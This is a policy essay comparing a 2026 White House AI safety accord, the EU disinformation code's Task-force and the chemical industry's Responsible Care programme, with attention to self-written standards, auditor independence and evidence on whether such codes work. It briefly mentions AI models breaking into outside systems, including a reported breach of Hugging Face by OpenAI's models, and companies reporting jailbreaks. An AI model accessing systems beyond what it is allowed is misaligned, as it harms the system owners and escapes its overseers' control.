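The accord contains no numbers. Its wording also asks for less outside scrutiny than the GPAI Code, since it requires only "an" auditor, while the Code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators. But the accord goes further by also covering training. Most of the incidents that led to it happened during tests, so its auditors could be examining activity that the AI Office may have no power to examine.

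The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). This makes the six companies a signatory forum, at least on paper. The text does not specify how often they will meet, how they will make decisions or whether outsiders may attend.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The closest the text comes to a legal threat is a sentence saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes in full.

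### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on five commitments with deadlines. Stan (2026) listed the commitments on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The December list of companies includes Elon Musk's SpaceX instead of his xAI.

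| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large it is and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the audit covers and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
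| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which checks compliance | Whether the committee must publish anything |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has yet defined.

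The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors could warn them if a draft is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write a standard will later judge a company against the auditor's own work, which American rules forbid financial auditors to do. The board committees also have a timing problem, because they aim to review compliance by the day the standards are due, and their first meetings can hardly examine how well the standards work.

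The six companies will probably meet most of these dates. All of them have published safety frameworks, unlike eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Four of the five new commitments also require only a team, a contract, an announcement or a meeting, and anyone can check whether those exist. Only the minimum standards could directly force a company to change how it handles a model, and outsiders know least about them.

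### Who writes the standards

The companies will write the January standards. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that they "would also set standards for internal controls", and no account mentions the government having a vote on them. It is less clear whether the companies will write the standards together. The word "internal" suggests that each will produce its own document, but the September accord commits all six to joint work on standards, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. Companies that draft rules in the same two months and talk to officials through the same association will probably produce similar rules, even without a formal agreement.

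Using the Forum would create a mismatch between its members and the accord's signatories. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, so they could influence standards they have not promised to follow. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not Forum members when METR compared the companies' frameworks in 2025. Unless they have joined since, they would hear from the task force through a body they don't belong to.

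The task force consists of officials with other jobs, including its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and a vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reported in *White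 House's AI task force gets to work*.

The task force has set dates and will collect incident reports, but it has no power under the accord to reject a weak standard. The AI Office, by contrast, can reject a lax reading of the Code. The task force's leaders warned companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but they named no penalty. The administration has informal leverage, such as federal contracts and, for Nvidia, chip export licences. Using it depends on officials who understand the standards well enough to object to them, and on a president who wants them to.

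In the earlier example of five companies, a regulator that rejected anything below 150 hours of testing stopped the least careful company from holding the others to 50 hours. No regulator does that here. A signatory that refused a strict joint standard would lose no legal benefit. It would risk some embarrassment, more than usual for a voluntary code because its leader signed beside the president, but embarrassment fades, and a standard may have to last for years.

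Ferguson's place on the task force also matters for competition law, because the FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce it. A government case against the companies for setting standards jointly now seems unlikely. Customers and rivals could still sue, as Hydrolevel did over the boiler code. A developer outside the group might have reason to sue if the six companies adopted a test that only the largest companies could afford.

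### What the auditors will check

An audit compares what a company does with a standard, so the result depends on who wrote the standard and how strictly the auditor reads it.

The accord's four layers resemble the way large American listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord lacks the public framework and the inspectors that apply to those companies. Under rules from 2003, their managers must judge financial controls against a recognised framework written by a body that has consulted the public, not a standard of the company's own. The outside auditor tests whether the controls are well designed and whether staff follow them. A separate board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, writes the auditing standards and inspects the auditors. Before then,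 the accountants' professional association set the standards.

Three imaginary companies illustrate the effect. Each has written a rule on how quickly staff must investigate an alert that a model may have broken into an outside system.

| Company | Its own rule | Time its staff take | Audit against its own rule | Audit against a shared 7-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day | 1.5 days | Fails | Passes |
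| B | 7 days | 5 days | Passes | Passes |
| C | 30 days | 20 days | Passes | Fails |

Company A is the fastest and the only one that fails against its own rule. The easiest way for it to pass next year is to change the rule to two days. A shared seven-day rule would correct this by failing the slow company and passing A, but A would learn that it could take seven days and still pass. If C refuses to accept anything stricter than 30 days and the others give way, all three pass and nobody learns anything from the audits. A could then take 20 times as long as it does now and still pass.

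*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues, sets out what a serious audit would involve. Outsiders would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor can verify claims even if the company wrote its own rules, as in the first audit in the table, but needs a standard from somewhere else to judge whether the company's practices are good enough. The accord provides for verifying claims, but it will provide for judging practices only if the companies' joint standards are stricter than what the laggards already do.

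The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Six companies will test both warnings by hiring auditors in the same four weeks without an agreed level of assurance to request.

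Auditor independence is another difficulty, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides strong evidence of this problem from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. It is unclear which of these changes mattered most, and measuring smoke is much simpler than assessing an AI model. Still, the six companies could, at little cost,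 pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

The accord names only one recipient for the auditors' reports, the committee of the company's own board. It also says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but it is hard to see how they could be confident without reading at least a summary of the reports.

### The case for and against

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The six companies went from signing to dated commitments in just over nine weeks, while the GPAI Code took more than nine months to draft and missed its legal deadline. Congress has not agreed on a federal AI law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force.

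Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He has a point, since companies know the most about their own models, and California's law relies on that. But if outsiders cannot understand the models, the outside auditors the accord depends on won't achieve much either.

Several signatories defended the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg and Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute judged the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about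 governing advanced AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects this approach. He told NPR that the "only way" to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and changing the developers' race, whose harms fall on the public. He is right that the accord does nothing about the race. It asks companies to check and fix their controls, but not to delay a model if they can't fix them.

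The first-step argument also has a weak point. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies that expect no law need to offer very little. Trump opposes federal legislation, which removes much of the companies' reason to keep the promises his government asked for. State laws and the EU still put some pressure on them. The task force may add more if it recommends rules when its 120 days end in February.

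Trump suggested another motive. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he said, and he expected them to police each other. Barnett and King's study of chemical accidents supports the first point, because an accident at one firm hurt the others' share prices. The second is doubtful, because companies can police each other only if they can see what the others do, and under the accord the evidence goes to six separate boards.

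The accord still has some legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has often treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. California can fine a large developer for not following its published framework, so any company that copies its January standards into that framework makes them enforceable. In both cases, companies risk punishment for breaking their promises but not for promising too little, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the standards vague.

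Courts may also look at the standards when someone sues over harm. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' breach of Hugging Face. In American negligence law, following common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. A federal appeals court established this in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, after tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owners liable even though they argued that few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A weak joint standard would therefore help an AI company in court but would not guarantee that it won.

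### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two broader pledges followed within ten weeks. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security appeared in November 2026. CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, objected that it could not be enforced.

In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for the responsible development of AI. King Charles III had invited them and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

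CeSIA's objection probably applies to the Dumfries House Principles as well, and it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for interpreting either text. The principles commit developers to "a human-centred approach". One company could read this as a call for software that assists call-centre workers, while another could replace the workers and say that its customers get a human-centred service. An auditor would have no basis for choosing between these interpretations. But the vagueness also limits the harm, since no engineer will cut a safety test because ten general principles allow it.

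The main drawback of having several pledges is probably confusion about which one counts. OpenAI has now signed the Seoul commitments, the GPAI Code, the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles, and only the GPAI Code has a regulator that can reject the company's interpretation.

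## The EU taskforce on online disinformation

The Commission took much of the AI taskforce's rulebook from the Permanent Task-force of the EU's code on online disinformation. Large platforms agreed the first version of that code in 2018, but it had no measurable targets, and in 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to fix it. On 16 June 2022, 34 companies and organisations signed a stronger version. According to the signatories' own account (Code of Conduct on Disinformation, *The Code*), it has 43 commitments and 128 detailed measures, including cutting off advertising income to people who spread false stories, labelling political adverts, giving researchers data and supporting fact-checkers.

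The signatories wrote the 2022 version so that it could later work alongside the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including disinformation. Since 1 July 2025 the code has counted as a code of conduct under the DSA. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* explains that independent auditors must now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. Signing is one recognised way to reduce risk, but as with the GPAI Code, it does not prove that a company obeys the law.

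### Who sits on it and how it decides

The main difference from the AI taskforce is that platform companies are in a minority. In February 2025 the code had 42 signatories. Eleven were civil society or research groups, seven were fact-checkers, nine supplied tools such as website ratings, four came from the advertising industry and four were smaller platforms. The other seven were Google, Meta, TikTok, three Microsoft services and a trade association.

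All signatories commit to taking part in the Task-force, which the Commission chairs. Europe's media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, also have seats. The full Task-force meets at least every six months, and smaller groups work on particular subjects between meetings. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, coordinates the elections group with two other organisations that are not platforms. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites, describes its role in two other groups as independent scrutiny of what the signatories provide.

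These members have financial interests of their own. The code commits platforms to paying fact-checkers fairly, and it encourages advertisers to use the kind of ratings that some other signatories sell. But these interests mostly favour a stricter reading of the code, so they balance those of the platforms. A forum of regulated firms has no members who do this.

The Task-force decides by consensus, so in principle a small fact-checking group has the same veto as Google. In practice the veto is much more useful to platforms, because it favours whoever is content with the status quo, however many critics have seats. If the members cannot agree on how much data platforms should hand over, the platforms carry on as before and the researchers get nothing.

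### The indicators that were meant to measure disinformation

The code uses two kinds of measurement. Service-level indicators count what a company does, such as the adverts it removes. Structural indicators are supposed to show how much disinformation people encounter on each platform and whether the code is reducing it. A platform that labels a million false posts but misses 50 million could report a high service-level figure, and only a structural indicator would reveal the problem.

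Under Commitment 41 the signatories had nine months, until March 2023, to publish a first set of structural indicators. The platforms would supply the data, and the other signatories would do the measuring. EDMO drew up a proposal at the Commission's request and presented it in September 2022. Its central idea was to take a random sample of public posts in each country, weighted by views, and have independent researchers judge how many were false.

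EDMO (2023) reports that the working group reached no agreement in December 2022 because the data the platforms offered did not allow a fair comparison between them. The platforms replied that they had done all they could within legal constraints. Privacy law does make some data hard to share, especially data about who reads what, but only the platforms knew what they could have provided.

In January 2023 the platforms began looking for a contractor instead, and the working group chose TrustLab, an American company that monitors harmful content. Its first study came out in September 2023, about six months late, and covered two of EDMO's six indicators.

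| EDMO's indicator (2022) | What it would show | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common disinformation is | TrustLab measured a different version in 2023 and 2024 |
| Sources | Which accounts spread it | TrustLab measured it in 2023 and 2024 |
| Audience | Who sees it and reacts to it | The group first agreed to include it, but neither study described the audience |
| Demonetisation | Who earns money from it | In neither study; EDMO itself found it too hard to measure for now |
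| Fact-checking | What platforms spend on fact-checking and what it achieves | In neither study |
| Investment in the code | What signatories spend on carrying it out | In neither study |

TrustLab could not draw random samples because it had no access to the platforms' internal data. It bought data from brokers and typed keywords linked to known false stories into each platform's search box. Its analysts then judged what share of the results was false or misleading, which it called discoverability. EDMO had proposed measuring prevalence, the share of all viewed posts that are false. Suppose people view 10,000 posts on a platform, 200 of them about vaccines, and 60 of those 200 are false. If nothing else is false, prevalence is 0.6%, but 30% of the results of a search for vaccine stories might be false. Both figures are useful, but only prevalence shows how much false content an ordinary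 user sees.

The first study, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023), examined 6,155 posts in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Discoverability was 43% on Twitter, 31% on Facebook and 8% on YouTube. False posts drew about twice as much engagement as other posts on Twitter, but about a twentieth as much on TikTok.

The second, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), added France and tripled the number of posts. Facebook did worst at 44% and YouTube best at 9%. Both studies also estimated the share of sampled accounts that were actively spreading disinformation. The 2024 study normally counted an account if it met at least five of nine criteria, such as posting hoaxes or having no profile picture.

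| Platform | Disinformation accounts, 2023 | Disinformation accounts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (X) | 8.7% | Not measured |
| Facebook | 7.8% | 12% |
| TikTok | 5.5% | 5% |
| Instagram | 5.2% | 9% |
| LinkedIn | 1.9% | 2% |
| YouTube | 0.8% | 2% |

The increases do not prove that Facebook and Instagram got worse, because the countries, keywords and sample sizes changed between the studies. For the same reason, the two studies cannot show whether the code was working, which the indicators were meant to show.

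Of the posts that TrustLab judged false in the 2024 study, 94% on TikTok and 96% on Instagram had no warning label, and 99% on Facebook had no link to a fact-check. Across the three platforms, 84 of 3,247 such posts were marked. The count is somewhat unfair to the platforms, because a search cannot find posts they have already removed, and they may have added labels later. Even so, it is a poor result for companies that had promised to use fact-checkers' work more consistently.

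Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn commissioned and paid for both studies. TrustLab wrote that it had developed its method without their input, and its unflattering results support this. Funders can still influence a study by limiting its questions, without interfering with its findings. The first study's budget, for example, was too small to cover a proposal to examine what each platform's feed recommends to users, which is where many people come across false stories.

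*Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024), a proposal that Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues prepared for EDMO, describes an "inherent conflict of interest" in signatories judging their own code. It calls for an independent research project with secure multi-year funding and suggests that signatories could pay into a common fund. The Gujarat experiment, in which a central fund paid the pollution auditors, gives some support to that idea.

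### What outsiders made of the companies' reports

Besides the indicators, the largest platforms must report on their own compliance every six months. Nine academics systematically analysed everything Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter wrote in their first reports, from early 2023. EDMO Ireland's *Major Platforms Disinformation Fight Under Scrutiny in new CoP Monitor Report* (2023) summarised their conclusion that the companies claimed to take disinformation seriously but gave too little evidence of it. Mündges and Park's *But did they really?* (2024), a journal article, later studied the same reports. Kirsty Park had also led the earlier review, so the two studies are not fully independent.

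*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), a later evaluation, covered January to June 2024. It assessed effectiveness as well as compliance in areas such as media literacy, tools that help users recognise disinformation, and support for researchers. According to Pulse-Z's *From Promises to PR*, only Google earned a "high" rating on fact-checking, while Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were rated "low" or "partial". A recurring weakness was that platforms described their labels but rarely explained whether the labels worked.

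These ratings depend heavily on what companies chose to write, so a careful company that reported poorly would score badly. This problem is less serious because the code requires the reports to be detailed enough for outsiders to assess each commitment. EDMO also sits on the Task-force whose members it was grading, but its researchers were not noticeably lenient.

### Twitter leaves

The first reports made it easy to see which company was doing least. On 9 February 2023 the Commission said that Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, lagged behind Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and urged it to do more, as Rappler reported. In late May Twitter withdrew from the code, which a signatory can do simply by notifying the Task-force.

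TrustLab's first study was already under way and kept Twitter in, and Twitter had the highest discoverability of disinformation among the six platforms. The 2024 study left Twitter out. This removed the worst performer from the forum's own statistics and made the remaining group look better, although no platform had improved as a result.

Leaving the code did not release Twitter, now called X, from the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included an inadequate public register of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, both of which are subjects the code covers. But the fine came two and a half years after the exit, and meanwhile X's competitors were writing reports twice a year. A company in X's position might reasonably conclude that leaving had done it little harm.

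After Twitter left the code, the other signatories stayed and new organisations joined. The remaining platforms may have stayed because they expected the code to make their dealings with the Commission easier once the DSA applied.

### Dropping commitments before the audits began

According to the European Commission, signatories decide which commitments to sign up to, and each lists its choices in a subscription document. A signatory may later drop commitments that "cease to be relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its services, which is less conspicuous than withdrawing from the code. The signatory must explain why and discuss the change with the Task-force, but the Task-force cannot block it.

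The European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) contains the October 2024 version of the code, which set out how to make such changes before the code came under the DSA. A company would show the Task-force its new list, discuss it and submit it with its request for recognition. The Commission would then assess the shortened lists rather than the original ones.

In January 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the Commission that building fact-checks into Search and YouTube "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services", and that Google would drop its fact-checking commitments before the disinformation code gained legal weight. Other large platforms also reduced their commitments. The signatories submitted their documents that month, and in February the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code.

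Google was the company rated "high" for fact-checking in the first half of 2024. Its case resembles the danger in the earlier example of testing hours, in which the most careful company cuts back to what the others do. The approaching audits were probably not its only reason, since Google may have been right that fact-checks suit a search engine badly, and American politics had turned against fact-checking by then. But the audits did make it more burdensome to keep a promise it disliked.

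Suppose a platform has signed up to 100 measures and carries out 80. From July 2025, an auditor would report 20 failures. If the platform dropped those 20 measures beforehand, the auditor would report none, although users would see no difference. Legal weight makes a code more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less when they can choose their commitments one by one.

Under the code, the auditors also depend on each platform for the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The signatories expect these benchmarks to differ between companies, so a pass could mean different things at different companies, as with the White House accord.

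### What the threat of exit did to the standard

Apart from some technical amendments and small changes to the preamble, the code that came under the DSA was the 2022 version, with all 43 commitments. If signatories had been obliged to accept every commitment, the platforms would have had to argue for weaker wording, and under a consensus rule they might have got it. Letting them opt out avoided weakening the text but lowered the standard in practice, because a strict commitment on fact-checking has no effect on a platform that has not signed it.

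The Commission had little to bargain with. If it had refused to recognise a code from which large platforms had removed important parts, no platform would have had auditable commitments on disinformation. It could still question a company under the DSA about how it reduces risk without fact-checkers, but that is slower, and the company can defend whatever alternative it prefers.

The number of signatories is a misleading measure of how much platforms have committed to. It rose from 34 in 2022 to 42 in February 2025, while Twitter left and the large platforms cut their commitments. It may still be growing. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) announced that QuotaClimat, a French group that campaigns for better reporting on climate change, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. Such members add expertise and pressure, but they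 don't run platforms on which disinformation spreads.

The indicators stalled in December 2022, while all the large platforms were still members, because nobody could measure disinformation properly without data that only the platforms held. Their control of that data probably weakened the forum as much as the threat of leaving did.

### The case for the Task-force

The Task-force's defenders can point out how little anyone knew before it existed. The 2018 code had no agreed indicators. The 2022 version created a common reporting template, with figures for each member state, and a website, the Transparency Centre, where anyone can read the reports. Agence Europe's *European Transparency Centre to shed light on platforms’ commitments to fight disinformation* described the first reports, which included the advertising revenue that platforms had kept from reaching people who spread disinformation.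 The outside evaluators relied on these reports, and the Commission could single out Twitter in February 2023 because five companies had reported at the same time under the same code.

The platforms that stayed have kept reporting. In March 2026 they published their first reports since the code came under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). This common data is an achievement, and a forum of companies alone would have had less reason to produce it. Other researchers could also still build on EDMO's proposal after the working group failed, because the proposal was public.

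The most ambitious measurement so far came from outside the Task-force's working group. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) reports on a project by fact-checkers, academics and technical specialists, some from organisations that signed the code. They measured how common false content was on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They also measured how much influence repeat offenders had compared with credible sources, and the extent to which repeat offenders earned money from their content, which TrustLab's studies had not covered. Check First, one of the partners, lists X among the platforms, so leaving the code no longer kept a company out of the comparison.

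The team repeated the exercise in October 2025. MediaWell's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that the results matched the first round closely enough for the team to conclude that it was measuring lasting features of the platforms. This consistency is encouraging for the method but less so for the code, which had been open to audit for three months by then. Three months is too short to judge the audits, but later rounds could show whether they make a difference.

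## Chemicals: Responsible Care

The chemical industry's voluntary code has a much longer record than the one on disinformation. Researchers have traced its American members' pollution and accidents from the late 1980s to 2010. Companies assessed themselves for most of that period, and outside auditors checked them for the last five years.

Canada's association of chemical producers drew up the Responsible Care programme for its members in the mid-1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian version, describe it as an attempt to change companies' culture as well as their procedures. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme.

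The American chemical industry took up Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, launched its version in 1988, and members ratified it in October 1989. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, to adopt Responsible Care, so a company that wanted the association's lobbying also had to accept its safety code.

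### What the codes asked for

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, the transport of chemicals, and product stewardship, which means taking some responsibility for how suppliers and customers handle a product.

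The codes required companies to set up procedures but rarely specified results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing" reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices. The transport code called for measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company judged what was appropriate. The word "adequate" leaves the same gap in the GPAI Code.

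Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Chief executives also met every quarter in regional leadership groups, where those from leading firms pressed the laggards to do more. These groups were the programme's nearest equivalent to a signatory forum. They compared members' progress on the codes but did not settle how much pollution a company ought to cut. A chief executive who had interpreted a code loosely could therefore truthfully tell the group that the company had fully implemented it.

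The groups also had little independent information. At first, only the consultant the association had hired to add up the results knew how each member was doing (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*, 2002). In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to carry out every practice, and it began giving the names of lagging firms to one of its committees. Board members and staff then contacted those firms. From 1998 each member had to publish at least one performance goal and report on it, and in June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them.

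Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. The association said it had never expelled anyone, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash notes that trade associations depend on their members' fees.

### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox tested whether this combination of peer pressure, shared advice and self-assessment reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of toxic chemical releases from American factories. Since 1987, factories with at least ten full-time employees have had to report to it if they handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical, normally 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and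 owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. They took the weights from an American law that sets how large an accidental spill must be before a company has to report it. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

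For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release, and compared each plant with that estimate. If paint factories with 200 workers typically released 50 weighted pounds, one that released 80 would score as dirtier than expected and one that released 30 as cleaner. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

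In 1990, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branches of the industry, and they were concentrated in the more polluting branches. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made almost only chemicals were more likely to belong, which fits the idea that they had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation.

After the programme started, members improved more slowly than other firms. Their scores worsened relative to comparable plants by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year, a small but statistically significant difference. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that controlled for all lasting differences between firms. The estimate had the same sign but was no longer significant. That test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them.

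They also found that before the 1990 launch, the association's members had cut their releases about as fast as other firms. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about two. The whole industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could cite a large decline, but its members did not drive the acceleration.

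King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, the programme had attracted too many poor performers and had not made them improve faster than other firms. The evidence that it did no good is fairly strong, but they advised caution about the weaker evidence that it slowed members' improvement. They suggested that the programme might even have helped non-members more, by directing critics' attention to them.

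### Who joins, and why expulsion matters

The presence of so many dirty firms looks like adverse selection. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) describes membership as partly a form of insurance for poor performers, because a company that has an accident can point to the industry's code as evidence that it was not negligent. A company with this protection has less reason to spend money on being careful. If many members reason this way, the practices that count as best in the industry may deteriorate.

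Selection explains only part of the pattern. Firms that joined after 1990 were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting worse. Many of the original members had also belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so they could not have joined to benefit from its reputation. The programme may simply have inherited the association's existing members, which were large and relatively dirty companies.

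Comparing associations helps to separate these explanations. In a 2003 article on adverse selection, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four American programmes run by the associations of chemical makers, chemical distributors, textile makers, and forest and paper companies. They found that dirtier firms tended to be over-represented unless an association had an explicit and believable threat to expel members that broke its rules. A company that does not intend to comply has less reason to join if it expects to be publicly expelled.

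The four associations also differed in other ways, as Nash's earlier chapter shows. Textile makers could belong to their association without adopting its environmental code, and only about a third adopted it. Those that did tended to supply brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own, so they wanted to stand out from competitors, whereas chemical makers wanted to improve the standing of the whole industry. The distributors' code told members to stop selling to customers whose practices conflicted with it, a more specific duty than most in Responsible Care. With only four programmes, nobody can be sure how much of the difference came from the threat of expulsion and how much from what members wanted out of the code.

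This comparison is worrying for AI codes because signatories of the GPAI Code cannot expel one another, although supervision by the AI Office may serve the same purpose.

### Members polluted more than similar plants

Firms chose whether to join, and their reasons may also have affected their pollution, a problem King and Lenox could not fully solve. A company that expected trouble cutting its releases might have joined to get advice, and its slow progress would then make the programme look worse than it was. A company already planning to clean up might have joined to get credit for it, making the programme look better than it was.

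Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which here are factors that affected whether a firm belonged to the programme but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Some of these came from the firm's other plants. For example, political pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it would not directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana that follows from that pressure is therefore better evidence of the programme's effect. Another instrument was whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

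Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme, and its pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%. All plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the 15.9% difference equalled roughly four years of normal progress.

These figures are less certain than their decimal points suggest. An earlier draft of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and put the effect on pollution intensity between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, which is compatible with no effect. Both versions found that the programme did not cut pollution by any useful amount, but they differ on whether it increased it, and I would not rely much on the larger number.

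The draft also compared the effect across plants and found significant reductions at only about 1% of members' plants. The programme looked worse for plants that had been clean to begin with than for dirty ones, where it may have led to some improvement. This resembles the example of testing hours in which the least careful company does more while the most careful one cuts back. The draft did not observe why the clean plants slipped, but their managers may have decided that the badge could partly replace low emissions as a sign of good conduct.

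### Members had fewer serious accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that companies had to report to the federal workplace safety agency because at least one person had died or three had gone to hospital.

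Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, but they were also larger and handled more dangerous materials. The study therefore estimated how many accidents the same plants would have had outside the programme. The study's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give both the raw and estimated rates.

| Plants | Serious accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
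| Non-members, as recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, as recorded | 1.59 |
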